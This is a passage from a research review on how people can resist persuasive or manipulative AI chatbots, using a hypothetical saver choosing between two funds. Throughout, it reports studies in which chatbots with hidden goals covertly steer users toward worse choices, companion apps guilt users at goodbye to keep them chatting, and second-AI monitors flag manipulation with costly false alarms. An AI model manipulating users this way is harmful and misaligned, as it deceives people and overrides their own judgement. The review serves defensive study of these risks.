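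Enjoying hard thinking may not protect users either. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) followed people through repeated conversations with AI. Those with a higher "need for cognition", meaning they enjoy effortful thinking, were more susceptible to persuasion, as were those who trusted AI more. These are correlations, but they give reason to doubt that engaged, argumentative users are safe.

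In the same study, people's convictions tended to stay near their starting point even after repeated sessions. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) likewise found that interacting with an AI about politics persuaded people little more than one generic message did. If these findings hold, a few extra rounds of argument add little risk of being persuaded. But when the choice was about money, the DeepMind studies found that the chatbot led many more people to switch funds than a set of written cards did.

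The evidence favours objecting over listening quietly. In the British experiment on intent disclosure, people who knew the chatbot's aim raised more objections, sent slightly more messages and changed their views less. But producing their own reasons seems to be what protects people, and Ines can do that without arguing with the chatbot. She could write down two objections, put the more important one to the chatbot once, and check its answer elsewhere. This would also reveal less about her worries than a long argument would. No experiment has compared this approach with arguing at length or saying nothing.

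She might also ask the chatbot for short replies, so that she has fewer claims to deal with, but this probably won't be enough. When Costello and colleagues told their debunking AI to be as brief as it could while still persuading, its replies were about half as long and worked about as well. The AI that lost its lead over the debaters had been limited to far shorter replies and a slower pace.

### Dismissing the machine

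Some people refuse to argue because they don't respect their opponent. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) draw on their reading of transcripts from Costello, Pennycook and Rand's original experiment, which used a chatbot against conspiracy theories. They looked at how people resisted the chatbot and found resistance especially important among those most invested in a theory.

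Many of these participants attacked the chatbot rather than its evidence. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Others said it couldn't see nuance or that liberals had programmed it. Wardle and colleagues call this negative anthropomorphism, because people attributed human failings such as naivety to the machine and used them as a reason to ignore it. Some lost patience, including one who wrote, "I can't argue with a computer."

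The chatbot often used techniques from motivational interviewing, although its instructions did not name the method. In this kind of counselling, the counsellor asks open questions, affirms what the client says and summarises it. A user who expects a persuader to be combative may not recognise one that begins by praising their objection.

Transcripts can't show whether the insults caused the resistance or only expressed it. Either way, this kind of resistance is a poor model for Ines, because it protected false beliefs from accurate information. "It's only a machine" applies equally to a chatbot that recommends the cheap fund. "It earns a commission on this fund" also discredits the source, but only on advice that the commission could distort, so she can still believe the chatbot about her credit card.

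Fransen and colleagues describe another drawback, which is that after one deceptive advertisement, people become more sceptical of unrelated advertisements from other companies. Wardle and colleagues similarly worry that people could come away from an argument with one chatbot believing that every chatbot is rigged.

### Leaving, and what happens at goodbye

Leaving avoids all of these problems if the user actually goes. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (Julian De Freitas and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,200 farewells across six popular companion apps. In more than a third, the chatbot answered with a tactic that could delay the user. It might say that the user was leaving too soon, hint at something it had been about to reveal, express hurt, ignore the goodbye, or role-play holding the user back.

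The researchers then reproduced these tactics in controlled chats, as part of experiments with about 3,300 American adults. The manipulative farewells increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times compared with a neutral one. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. They were especially curious when the chatbot hinted at a secret, and those who were angry wrote back to object to being kept in the chat.

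So the urge to argue can keep people in the conversation. Reactance may drive them away in the longer run, and manipulative farewells also made people more inclined to abandon the app and criticise it to others. But for the next few minutes, an angry user may keep sending messages just as a fascinated one would, which is what the app's owner wants.

This suggests that users should close the app without saying they're leaving, so the chatbot has no goodbye to answer. Nobody seems to have tested this. Ines might feel rude doing that to a person, but she doesn't owe the app an explanation. She should also turn off its notifications, or the next morning's reminder will restart the conversation.

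The findings may not fully apply to her case. Companion apps sell company, and their users often have feelings for the character they are leaving. A financial app has less attachment to exploit, though "Before you go, there's one thing about your fund you should know" would appeal to the same curiosity. One of the six apps, built for wellbeing, showed none of these tactics, so pressure at goodbye is avoidable.

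### What refusal lessons did for teenagers

From the 1980s, many American drug-education programmes had pupils practise turning down a cigarette or a drink. The lessons were based on the idea that teenagers give in because they lack the skill to refuse.

William Hansen and John Graham tested that idea in a school trial published in 1991. Some pupils practised resisting peer pressure, while others learned that fewer of their classmates drank and took drugs than they thought. The lessons about classmates reduced alcohol, cannabis and tobacco use, but refusal training alone had no clear effect. D.A.R.E., a programme in which police officers taught refusal skills among other things, did little better. Steven West and Keri O'Neal combined its evaluations in 2004 and found an average effect of 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing.

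A later study by Stewart Donaldson and colleagues helps explain the failure. Good refusal skills were linked to less drinking mainly among pupils who already thought drinking was unacceptable. The others had learned to refuse drinks they were willing to accept. The researchers also saw signs that practising refusals can do harm by suggesting to pupils that offers are very common and that everyone else drinks.

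Ines has a similar difficulty. She needs to know whether to say no to a chatbot, since saying no is easy once she wants to. A course that drilled her in polite refusals would help only after she had worked out how to judge a fund, and a course full of scheming chatbots might persuade her that all chatbots scheme.

### Deciding first, waiting and asking someone else

People resist pressure better once they have written down their own judgement. In 1955, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard asked people to judge the lengths of lines while others gave wrong answers. Those who had first written down their judgement gave in to the group much less often.

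A written opinion seems to be weaker protection against an AI. In the debater study, participants recorded their opinion of a policy just before talking to the AI, and it still moved them by a large amount, though they might have moved further without the rating. The evidence in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* is more encouraging. The surer people were of their first answer, the wider the gap between the AI's success with true answers and its success with false ones. Confidence may have helped them tell true answers from false ones, or they may have been confident because they knew the subject.

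Ines would do better to write down a test than a conclusion. She could write, "I will buy the fund with the lower total cost over twenty years, unless I learn that the two hold different investments." The last clause specifies which new fact should change her mind. If she wrote only "buy the cheap fund," she would resist good advice as firmly as bad. She can also set limits, such as fifteen minutes of conversation and no purchase that day. This advice is an inference from research on people, and no chatbot experiment has tested it.

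Sleeping on a decision is also untested against chatbots, and a night's wait may do little by itself. When Velez and colleagues used a hidden instruction to make a chatbot praise social media, about 60 percent of its effect on people's attitudes remained three weeks later. Ines will probably still like the expensive fund in the morning. The night gives her time without new arguments, like the delays that banks impose on suspicious payments, but she has to use that time to compare the fees.

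Ines could ask someone else. People under pressure often turn to others who already agree with them, which Fransen and colleagues list as a way of strengthening one's own view. If she rings a friend who bought the expensive fund last year, she will get reassurance but no independent check. An adviser who earns nothing from her choice would be better, and so would her brother, if he can do the sums without insulting her.

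Asking a second AI is quicker than asking a person, and it is available at any hour. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that this might help. In the study, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with a language model that argued either for or against it. The model could raise belief as well as lower it, and people rated the version that misled them as more informative and more collaborative than the version that corrected them. Later corrections reversed the harm.

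This shows that AI persuasion can be undone soon afterwards. But the researchers knew which claims needed correcting and made sure people received the correction. Ines has to think of asking, and then ask well. If she pastes in the first chatbot's case and asks whether it is right, the second may also focus on last year's returns. It would be safer to start afresh with another company's system, give it the two fees and the sum, and ask for the total cost of each fund. She can check that answer with a calculator. Such help may not make her a better judge on her own, as Rani and colleagues found with headlines.

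A user could also ask the first chatbot to be honest. In the conspiracy experiments, an instruction to give only accurate information greatly weakened the model's case for false theories. But the researchers wrote that instruction, and a user's request may not override the owner's instructions. Asking for honesty would also do little against a chatbot that already sells its fund with true statements.

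| What Ines could do | Evidence with chatbots | Evidence among people |
|---|---|---|
| Argue back | People argued less with a supposed AI and moved more; the models rarely conceded | Counterarguing went with the most resistance |
| Dismiss the source | Transcripts show people doing it; its effect is untested | Common, though few admit to it |
| Leave | Experiments show what delays people, but not whether leaving improves decisions | Common with advertising |
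| Write down a test and limits | None; inferred | Written judgements reduced conformity |
| Wait a night | None; inferred from how slowly effects fade | Time helps people who use it to think |
| Ask a person | Individual cases only | Depends on whom they ask |
| Ask a second AI | Corrections reversed false persuasion; choosing to ask is untested | Not applicable |

### Advice already in circulation

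In *How to Outsmart an AI*, a guide for readers of the magazine *Skeptic*, Zeller (2026) proposes that the familiar tools of sceptical thinking may help people recognise and resist manipulation by AI. Zeller also warns that a chatbot can keep a conversation going around the clock and change its approach when an argument fails. This warning is well founded, and it limits the proposal, because sceptical thinking is largely a way of contesting claims and a user who contests them one at a time inside the chat has to rely on stamina.

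MIT Sloan's guidance, which is for employers, recommends training staff to recognise an AI's persuasion tactics, checking its output outside the chat, and having a separate AI judge the results. The last two fit the evidence better than the first, since people can recognise a tactic and still be persuaded by it.

Older advice about scams may be the most useful. The US Federal Trade Commission tells consumers to resist pressure to act immediately and to talk to someone they trust before they pay. Neither step requires them to win an argument or identify a trick. The wording needs one change for chatbots, because some users would count the chatbot as someone they trust. "Ask a person who earns nothing from your choice" would be harder to misread.

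## Do alerts during the conversation work better than advice beforehand?

Ines could write down her test for a fund and forget it by the chatbot's fifth reply. A just-in-time warning appears next to a suspect message during the conversation, so it would reach her when she needs it. But the software that produces the warning has to read the whole conversation, and it will sometimes flag an honest chatbot or miss a manipulative one.

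### Alerts and briefings in the same experiment

Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, compared alerts with advice given beforehand. They randomly assigned 150 Americans to five groups of 30. Each participant planned a week in Paris with a chatbot and then used it to research a work presentation about social media.

The chatbot was instructed to use a manipulative technique in ten of its 28 replies. It might flatter the user, favour a brand, claim to have human memories, introduce a topic the user hadn't raised or encourage something risky. For example, it praised one Paris hotel at length and described another in a single plain sentence, although the first cost more and had lower ratings. Participants then chose whether to follow the chatbot's suggestion.

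Two groups read a briefing about the five techniques before they started, and one of them also had to write an example of a manipulative message. Two other groups had no briefing but saw a cartoon dog beside the chat. When a separate language model flagged a reply as manipulative, the dog barked and an alert appeared with the name of the suspected technique and a prompt to think again. One of these groups could dismiss the alert, while the other had to type a response before continuing.

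| Help that people received | Steered suggestions they followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7 percent |
| Briefing | 60.0 percent |
| Briefing and writing an example | 59.3 percent |
| Alert they could dismiss | 53.7 percent |
| Alert that required a response | 63.0 percent |

Only the alert that people could dismiss made a statistically significant difference compared with no help. It reduced compliance by 18 percentage points, though with 30 people per group the true effect could plausibly be about 8 to 28 points. Half the people without help chose the worse hotel, compared with 13 percent of those who saw this alert.

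This doesn't show that alerts work better than briefings. The gap was only 6.3 points, and the data are compatible with alerts being as much as 17 points better or 4 points worse. The study would have needed about 160 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a 6-point gap. The briefing reduced compliance by almost 12 points, which fell just short of significance after adjusting for the number of comparisons.

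Requiring people to write a response to the alert had no detectable benefit, although inoculation theory suggests that people resist better when they produce their own reasons. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that writing may have distracted people from examining the chatbot's message, but they didn't measure attention. People could also type anything, so some may have written a few words just to get past the alert.

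The choices had no real consequences, since nobody had to pay for the hotel. Following the chatbot wasn't always a mistake, either. A museum it suggested after praising someone's taste may still have been worth visiting. The compliance figures also leave out choices that followed ordinary replies, so they can't show whether the alerts made people reject good suggestions too.

### Resisting without noticing, and noticing without resisting

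Participants could flag any message they thought was manipulative, but 80 percent flagged none of the scripted ones. People who saw the dismissable alerts flagged 4.3 percent of these messages, hardly more than the 3.7 percent among people without help. The briefed groups flagged about 10 percent, but that difference could be due to chance. Afterwards, everyone rated from 1 to 7 how much manipulation had been present. The average was 3.1 among people who had seen the dismissable alerts and 3.5 among those without help.

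The alerts therefore changed what people chose without making them report more manipulation. Perhaps a barking dog makes people hesitate even if they never work out what is wrong with the message. Some people may have seen no point in flagging a message that the dog had already barked at, but this wouldn't explain their low ratings afterwards. The groups were also so small that a moderate increase in awareness could have gone undetected.

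People can also notice manipulation and still go along with it. Participants flagged the chatbot's claims to human memories or feelings more often than any other technique, yet they followed 73 percent of the suggestions that came with those claims. Those who were better at telling true news from false flagged more messages but were no less likely to follow the chatbot. In the book-shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the warning and labels roughly doubled people's accuracy at identifying the promoted books but did not reliably change what they chose.

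Ines may notice the chatbot flattering her and still buy the expensive fund, or she may compare the fees and buy the cheap one without suspecting the chatbot. A bank that wants to know whether its advice protects customers should therefore check what they buy, because a quiz about manipulation could mislead it in both cases.

Even so, an alert system that a chatbot can evade might help if evading it makes the chatbot less persuasive. When Salvi and colleagues told the shopping chatbot to hide its intent, people noticed the promotion less often, but the share who chose a sponsored book also fell by a third, to 40.7 percent. Nobody has tested whether a chatbot that adapts to alerts also becomes less persuasive.

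### A second AI that advises the user

An alert can also tell people what to do next. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a second AI that reads the conversation and advises the user privately. After each message from the chatbot, the second AI sends either nothing or a short note with a warning and one concrete step.

In the trial, 120 participants each discussed four decisions with a chatbot. They chose a job candidate, a business plan and one of three simulated investment funds, and decided which files a coding assistant could open. In two of the conversations, the chatbot had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund that earned the broker a high fee. In the other two, it gave honest help. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to have the adviser throughout.

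The chatbot achieved its hidden goal in 65.4 percent of the manipulative conversations without the adviser and 30.4 percent with it. The drop was largest for the investment decision, at 45 percentage points. In one conversation, the adviser pointed out that the broker kept pushing a fund despite the participant's sound arithmetic, and told the participant to "Stick to your calculations". The drop was smallest for the hiring decision, at 19 points, and could be due to chance.

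But in honest conversations, the share of people who reached the right decision fell by an average of 8.6 points when the adviser was present. The drop was especially clear in hiring and investment. When an honest broker focused on the fund with the best expected return, the adviser sometimes treated this as manipulation and reinforced people's fear of the worst outcome. Ines could similarly lose good advice if a consumer group recommended the cheap fund and her adviser mistook this for a sales pitch.

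The damage was smaller when the coding assistant had a legitimate reason to open a folder. People with the adviser were less willing to grant access, but they typically offered to share particular files instead of refusing to help.

Encouragingly, the adviser ran on a weaker model than the chatbot it monitored. But the trial can't show whether people benefited from the content of its notes, the interruptions, or knowing that something was checking for manipulation. Knowing this is similar to being warned before the chat, and no group received only a warning. The trial therefore shows that an adviser can help, but not that it works better than warning people beforehand.

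### Labels that reveal the chatbot's plan

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports the largest reduction. In its experiment, 488 Americans asked for advice from a chatbot that was secretly promoting a harmful belief. For example, the chatbot might push someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions.

About half of the participants used an ordinary chat window. After the third reply, the others saw a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. Labels then marked each manipulative reply, and participants could click to see the suspicious phrase, the tactic and the chatbot's hidden motive. Belief in the harmful claim rose by 15.3 points out of 100 without the alerts and by 3.3 points with them, a 78 percent smaller increase.

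The labels were based on unrealistically good information, because the researchers had the chatbot plan its tactic and motive before each reply and wrote the labels from that plan. The owner of Ines's investment app would have no reason to supply this information. When the researchers used software to identify tactics from the text alone, it agreed with human judges only slightly more often than chance. Even the two judges agreed only moderately with each other.

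The software in the experiment with the cartoon dog did better, matching the script on about 80 percent of replies. But that chatbot had instructions to use a few fairly obvious techniques, such as describing one option at much greater length than the other. A chatbot that steers people by carefully selecting true facts would probably be harder to detect.

The 78 percent figure is therefore better evidence of what alerts could achieve with inside information than of what an independent tool can do now. Some of the benefit may have come from learning the chatbot's motive, which an intent disclosure could reveal before the conversation. The experiment tested the notice, labels and explanations together, so it can't separate their effects.

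People who saw the labels rated the chatbot as much less ethical and reliable, but their intention to follow its advice fell less sharply. About 40 percent of their messages showed no resistance, and fewer than 5 percent challenged the chatbot's motives. The experiment had no honest chatbot, so it can't show whether the labels would also have turned people against good advice.

The researchers also worry about creating a "protective honeypot", in which alerts make people feel safe to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot. Their experiment couldn't test this, because participants had to send at least seven messages. Ines might stay for another hour because she expects the labels to flag every attempt to manipulate her, even though closing the app would protect her better.

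### When is an adviser worth its mistakes?

The trial by Wachowiak and colleagues makes it possible to estimate when a second AI, acting as an adviser, does more good than harm. Suppose 1,000 people each discuss a decision with a chatbot, and 100 of the chatbots are manipulative. The adviser would save 35 of those 100 people from being steered, but it would cause about 77 of the 900 people with honest chatbots to miss the right decision. If the two errors are equally bad, the 1,000 people as a group would be better off without the adviser.

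With 200 manipulative chatbots, the adviser would save 70 people and mislead about 69, so its benefits and costs would nearly balance. To find the exact threshold, let *p* be the share of conversations that are manipulative, and let *k* be how many times worse it is to be steered than to miss good advice. The benefits and costs are equal when:

35 × *k* × *p* = 8.6 × (1 − *p*)

This gives a threshold of *p* = 8.6 / (8.6 + 35*k*). If both errors are equally bad, *k* is 1 and the threshold is about 20 percent. If being steered is ten times as bad as the other error, the threshold falls to about 2.4 percent. If it is half as bad, the threshold rises to about 33 percent.

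Either error would cost Ines about the same, because she ends up in the expensive fund whether a manipulative chatbot talks her into it or a false alarm puts her off the cheap one. The adviser would therefore be worthwhile only if more than about a fifth of the chatbots she might consult were trying to steer her. The lower threshold would suit someone deciding whether to send their savings to a stranger, who could lose everything to a scam but might lose much less by missing a real opportunity.

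The calculation assumes that the adviser would change everyday decisions as much as it did in this trial, and that these effects stay the same however common manipulation is. But people might ignore an adviser whose alarms are usually false, and manipulative chatbots might learn to avoid detection. The calculation leaves out the time people spend reading notes and any loss of privacy. It also counts every missed decision as a complete loss, which overstates the harm the adviser does in cases like the coding task, where people found a reasonable alternative.

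The 8.6-point figure is also uncertain. Wachowiak and colleagues give no margin of error, but with roughly 120 honest conversations in each group, the true figure could plausibly be about ten points higher or lower. The threshold for equally harmful errors would be about 5 percent if the figure were 2 points and about 34 percent if it were 18. The calculation is therefore more useful for seeing which factors matter than for setting a precise rule.

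This suggests that people shouldn't leave such an adviser on all the time. Ines could switch it on when she asks about a purchase someone may profit from, and switch it off when she wants a recipe. A larger share of the conversations it monitored would then be manipulative, so the same error rates would do less harm.

### When people stop reading alerts

These experiments lasted one session each, so they can't show whether people would still heed the alerts after a month. In the cartoon dog experiment, people who could dismiss the alerts received about 13 of them over 28 replies, and about four of those alerts marked replies with no scripted technique. Few people would want to use a chatbot that showed an alert on almost every other reply.

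Doctors have long faced a similar problem with software that warns them about drug interactions or reminds them to offer tests. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined about 1.6 million alerts and reminders sent to 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York. The typical clinician accepted about 19 percent of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

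Clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit, and 10 percent less likely for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. These are correlations, and clinicians who received more reminders may have had more complicated patients. Ancker and colleagues did not find that acceptance of six newly introduced reminders declined steadily over time. This suggests that too many uninformative alerts may be a bigger problem than familiarity alone.

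Computer security research cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues shows that people also tune out repeated warnings, and that varying a warning's appearance slows this effect. In a three-week trial, 102 American students downloaded phone apps, with instructions to reject any that asked for a risky permission, such as charging their credit card. At first they rejected 87 percent of the risky apps. By the end, students who always saw the same warning rejected 55 percent, while those whose warning kept changing its appearance rejected 76 percent.

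An alert system for Ines should therefore interrupt her rarely. It could ignore flattery and alert her only when the chatbot recommends a particular fund without giving its total cost. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review of hospital alerts, describes a similar remedy, in which software ranks alerts by severity. This has proved feasible at individual hospitals, but nobody has tested it over months with people who use chatbots.

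### Who runs the second AI?

The owner of Ines's investment app would be a poor choice to run the adviser, because it profits when the adviser overlooks the commission. Her bank might do better, unless it sells its own funds and the adviser warns her more readily about a rival's funds than about the bank's. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe their tool as a second layer of persuasion, because it changed people's choices without making them more aware of manipulation. They argue that independent auditors should check the alert system as well as the chatbot, since someone with a hidden goal could use the same method to steer people.

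An adviser can be biased even without a commercial motive. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that it might be more suspicious of some values or groups than others. An auditor could test for this by giving the adviser equally honest conversations that differ only in the speaker's politics or background.

The adviser also has to read everything Ines tells the chatbot, which may include her income, debts and worries. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a survey in which 82 percent of people rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. They add that a company monitoring many conversations could work out which users were easiest to steer. In their own experiment, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the steered suggestions, so a list of trusting users would be valuable to a dishonest seller.

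Running the adviser on the user's own device would reduce this risk. The tool with the cartoon dog ran on the researchers' server, but they chose a freely available type of model that could later run locally. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a browser extension that highlights wording likely to exploit mental shortcuts and can work entirely offline. Users can also choose online processing, which is more capable but less private.

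People could come to obey even a private, well-meaning adviser without thinking. In the trial by Wachowiak and colleagues, people rated their trust in the adviser at 3.9 out of 5. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) cites a study in which people tended to adopt an AI's judgements about the credibility of posts even when they had been right and the AI was wrong. The same habit may partly explain the worse decisions in honest conversations, though the adviser could also have made people more cautious in general.

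Dependence on an adviser would matter most when the adviser is unavailable. The chatbot that Rani and colleagues tested did not make people better at judging news on their own. But nobody has tested whether people who use an adviser for months become better or worse at resisting a persuasive chatbot without the adviser's help.

The persuader may also be able to answer the adviser. In the trial, the chatbot couldn't see the private notes, but Ines could easily paste one into the chat and ask whether it was true, and the chatbot would probably offer a reassuring explanation. Scam victims have done much the same with warnings from a payment platform.

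A note is safer when she can check it without trusting either AI. She has to take the adviser's word for "This chatbot is manipulating you," but after reading "It hasn't told you the total fee over twenty years," she can look up the fees and calculate the total. That calculation will help her choose the cheaper fund even if the adviser is wrong about the chatbot.

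## How can one test whether advice works against a persistent AI?

Every experiment so far leaves out some part of Ines's situation. Most lasted a single session, many had no honest chatbot, and the eight-week field experiment allowed its chatbot to raise the subject only once per conversation. Nobody has run the study the bank would need to find out whether its letter would protect her. Researchers would give savers a chatbot and some money to invest, send the letter to some of them, and record what they all buy over several weeks.

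### What to measure

Suppose that without the letter, 60 of 100 savers follow a manipulative chatbot into the worse of two funds, and with the letter only 40 do. The letter protects 20 people. Suppose also that when an honest chatbot recommends the better fund, 80 of 100 savers follow it without the letter but only 72 do with it. The letter keeps 8 people from following good advice, so its net benefit is 20 − 8 = 12.

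More generally, let *M* be the percentage who follow the manipulative chatbot and *H* the percentage who follow the honest one:

Net benefit = (*M* without letter − *M* with letter) − (*H* without letter − *H* with letter)

The formula gives the two chatbots equal weight, so a letter that made savers equally suspicious of both would score zero, however many people it protected from the manipulative one. The bank could later adjust the weights for how common manipulation is and how much harm each mistake does.

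*Train Yourself as an LLM* shows why researchers should test directly whether people respond differently to ethical and potentially malicious requests. Its exercise, in which people play a language model in training, cut their odds of being persuaded by 42 percent across three scenarios. The paper suggests that people did respond differently to the two kinds of request, but persuasion fell at least slightly in every scenario, including one in which the chatbot gave ethical hotel recommendations.

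### Nine groups of savers

The researchers would randomly assign each saver to receive the bank's letter, a letter of equal length about choosing passwords, or no letter. They would also randomly assign each saver a manipulative chatbot that covertly promotes the worse fund, an honest one that recommends the better fund and explains why, or a neutral one that talks only about travel. The three letter conditions and three chatbots combine to make nine groups.

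The manipulative and honest chatbots should use the same model, write replies of similar length and send the same number of reminders. Otherwise savers might resist one chatbot more than the other just because it sends more reminders.

The neutral chatbot shows what the letter does when nobody is trying to persuade the reader. The bank's letter suggests comparing fees, so some people would choose the better fund as soon as they read it. That would be useful financial education, but it wouldn't show that they could resist a persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues used a similar control group.

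Most of the possible harms show up when researchers compare savers who received the bank's letter with savers who received nothing:

| How the letter could backfire | Chatbot | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| It pushes savers towards the persuader | Manipulative | More of them buy the worse fund |
| It reassures them too much | Manipulative | More feel sure they would notice steering, but no more can name the promoted fund |
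| It turns them against good advice | Honest | Fewer follow the recommendation |
| It prolongs conversations | Manipulative | They chat for longer without choosing better |
| It makes them secretive | Manipulative or honest | Fewer mention the chatbot to an independent adviser months later |
| It scares them off investing | Neutral | More leave their money in cash |

The letter about passwords helps to identify the cause of any harm. If it does as much harm as the bank's letter, the cause may be that people dislike being lectured by their bank. If only the bank's letter does harm, the cause is something in its content.

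Participants should be assigned to groups at random. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* describes an experiment in which advisers were either helpful or mixed, and either human or AI, much as this study combines letters with chatbots. But 66 of the 141 people in its AI groups were there because the software had found no human partner for them within three minutes. They may have differed from the other participants, for instance by taking part at a quieter time of day.

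### A chatbot that comes back

Velez and colleagues offer a model for a study that lasts weeks. They paid participants $4 for each week with at least ten conversations, but participants rarely discussed the chosen topic. A weekly decision on the topic would avoid this problem. Each saver could receive $10 a week for six weeks and put it into one of two fictional funds, with the chatbot available for advice.

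The researchers would invent both funds, so they would know which was better. In some weeks the better fund should have the higher fee, perhaps because it includes a bonus worth more than the extra cost. A saver who always picks the lower fee would then make mistakes, and so would a saver who always does the opposite of what the chatbot recommends.

The chatbot in the disclosure experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr couldn't adapt to the card people had seen. This kept the comparison clean, but a real persuader can learn about a warning from the user. In the new study, the software should still hide each saver's group from the chatbot. But it should let the chatbot remember earlier weeks, answer every objection and send two reminders after a refusal. If Ines writes that her bank told her to compare fees, the chatbot can try to talk her out of comparing them.

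Researchers also have to check that the manipulative chatbot actually tries to persuade people. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, a separate model judged whether the AI had tried to persuade people in the assigned direction. One version of GPT-4o did so in at least 97 percent of conversations, but the newer GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories. If the chatbot in the savings study refused to promote the worse fund, savers would seem resistant even though it hadn't tried to persuade them.

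Three months after the last decision, the researchers would invite everyone to make one more decision, using an app with a different name and design. Savers who had learned only to distrust the first chatbot would do no better with the new one. Velez and colleagues planned a second survey four weeks after their first, but cancelled it because the effect in the first was so small. This follow-up should go ahead regardless of the early results, because secrecy may take months to cause harm.

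### Real money and freedom to leave

People may take more care when a choice has consequences. In one of the American warning experiments, Orchinik and Rand asked participants for their opinions and also asked which of two housing organisations should receive a $100 donation. In the savings study, participants would keep whatever their funds were worth at the end. Sixty dollars is far less than Ines's $20,000, so the study might still underestimate how carefully she would check, but researchers can't let people risk their own savings.

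Savers should also be free to close the chat after one reply, or never open it. They would still choose a fund, and the researchers would count them in their original group. Analysing only those who kept talking would leave out the savers whom the letter had prompted to leave, and prompting people to leave may be one of the letter's most useful effects.

Participants who leave the study altogether are a bigger problem, especially if more leave one group than another. In the second experiment by Orchinik and Rand, 7.9 percent of unwarned participants dropped out after assignment, compared with 10.3 percent of those who got the general warning and 11.6 percent of those who were also told which side the AI would take. These differences could be due to chance, and excluding the last group hardly changed the overall result.

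Such losses could account for the letter's entire apparent benefit. Suppose each group starts with 100 savers. Without the letter, 92 finish and 46 of them buy the worse fund (50 percent). With the letter, 88 finish and 35 of them buy it (about 40 percent), so the letter seems to help by 10 percentage points. But if all 12 missing letter readers bought the worse fund and none of the 8 missing people in the other group did, the totals would be 47 with the letter and 46 without it, and the letter would have had no benefit.

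Researchers can make that worst case less likely by paying people to complete the final questionnaire even if they have stopped using the chatbot. Velez and colleagues paid $10 for theirs and got answers from 81 percent of each group. They also checked that the people who answered were similar across groups, since different kinds of people could drop out of each group even at equal rates.

### Why before-and-after change misleads

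Many experiments measure an opinion, have an AI argue against it, and measure it again. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), for example, people rated an immoral event from 1 to 9. The chatbot was instructed to try to raise ratings that were below 5 and lower those above 5.

If an AI argues against whatever view a person first reports, comparing answers before and after the conversation can make it look persuasive even when it has no effect. Suppose it has no effect on 1,000 people without a firm view on a policy, who answer either 35 or 65 out of 100 each time they are asked, with equal chances, depending on their mood. About 500 first answer 65, so the AI argues for a lower number. When asked again, about half of them say 65 and half say 35, for an average of about 50. The AI argues for a higher number with the people who first answered 35,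 and they also average about 50 the second time. Both groups therefore seem to have moved about 15 points in the AI's direction.

Real opinions are steadier than this, so the false shift is smaller, but it can still distort the results. Suppose opinions move 12 points without a warning and 8 points with one, and 5 points of each shift are false. The warning has cut the real effect from 7 points to 3, which is more than half, but comparing 12 with 8 makes the cut look like only a third. Orchinik and Rand acknowledge that their own before-and-after figures have this problem.

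The neutral chatbot solves this problem by showing how far answers drift on their own. Setting the direction of persuasion without regard to people's first answers also helps. In the savings study, researchers would randomly choose which of the two names to give the better fund, so the chatbot would sometimes argue for a saver's first choice and sometimes against it.

### How many people it takes

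In sample-size calculations, *d* is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. The British intent disclosure reduced persuasion by *d* = 0.25. If about half of savers would otherwise buy the worse fund, an effect of that size would stop roughly 12 in every 100 from doing so. To compare two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

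The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. With *d* = 0.25, the formula gives about 250 people per group. With 30 people per group, as in the experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, a study can reliably detect only effects of about *d* = 0.72 or more.

The net benefit is harder to measure because it depends on four averages, each with its own random error. If *δ* is the difference between the letter's effects with the two chatbots, in standard deviations, the total for all four groups is:

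*N* = 16 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *δ*²

If the letter reduces following by 0.25 with the manipulative chatbot and not at all with the honest one, *δ* is 0.25 and the study needs about 2,000 people. If it also reduces following by 0.125 with the honest chatbot, *δ* is only 0.125. Halving *δ* quadruples the number of people needed, to about 8,000. Researchers should plan for the larger number, because a letter that makes people wary of the manipulative chatbot will probably make them a little wary of the honest one too.

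The other five groups could be smaller. With 250 people in each, about 9,250 people would need to finish the study, so about 11,400 would need to start it if 19 percent dropped out. Velez and colleagues had to invite nearly five million voters to enrol 4,423, so recruitment could be expensive.

Asking savers at the outset how they would divide their money would make the study cheaper. If those answers had a correlation of 0.7 with the final ones, adjusting for them would cut the number of participants needed roughly in half. A small pilot would show whether 0.7 is realistic. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) describes how one team used pilot data to simulate its experiment before deciding how many people to recruit. The team wanted a 90 percent chance of detecting an effect, which takes about a third more people than an 80 percent chance.

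Researchers could also have every saver use both chatbots, as Wachowiak and colleagues did in their single-session trial of a second AI. This design needs fewer people, but over several weeks a saver who caught one chatbot misleading them might stop trusting the other.

### Judging influence when there is no right answer

Political choices can't be judged by comparing fees, so a study of political advice needs another standard. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes comparing how a chatbot changes people's opinions with how a deliberative poll changes them. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens give their opinions, read balanced material, discuss it in small groups, question competing experts and then give their opinions again. People who disagree about a policy might still accept this as a fair way to change minds.

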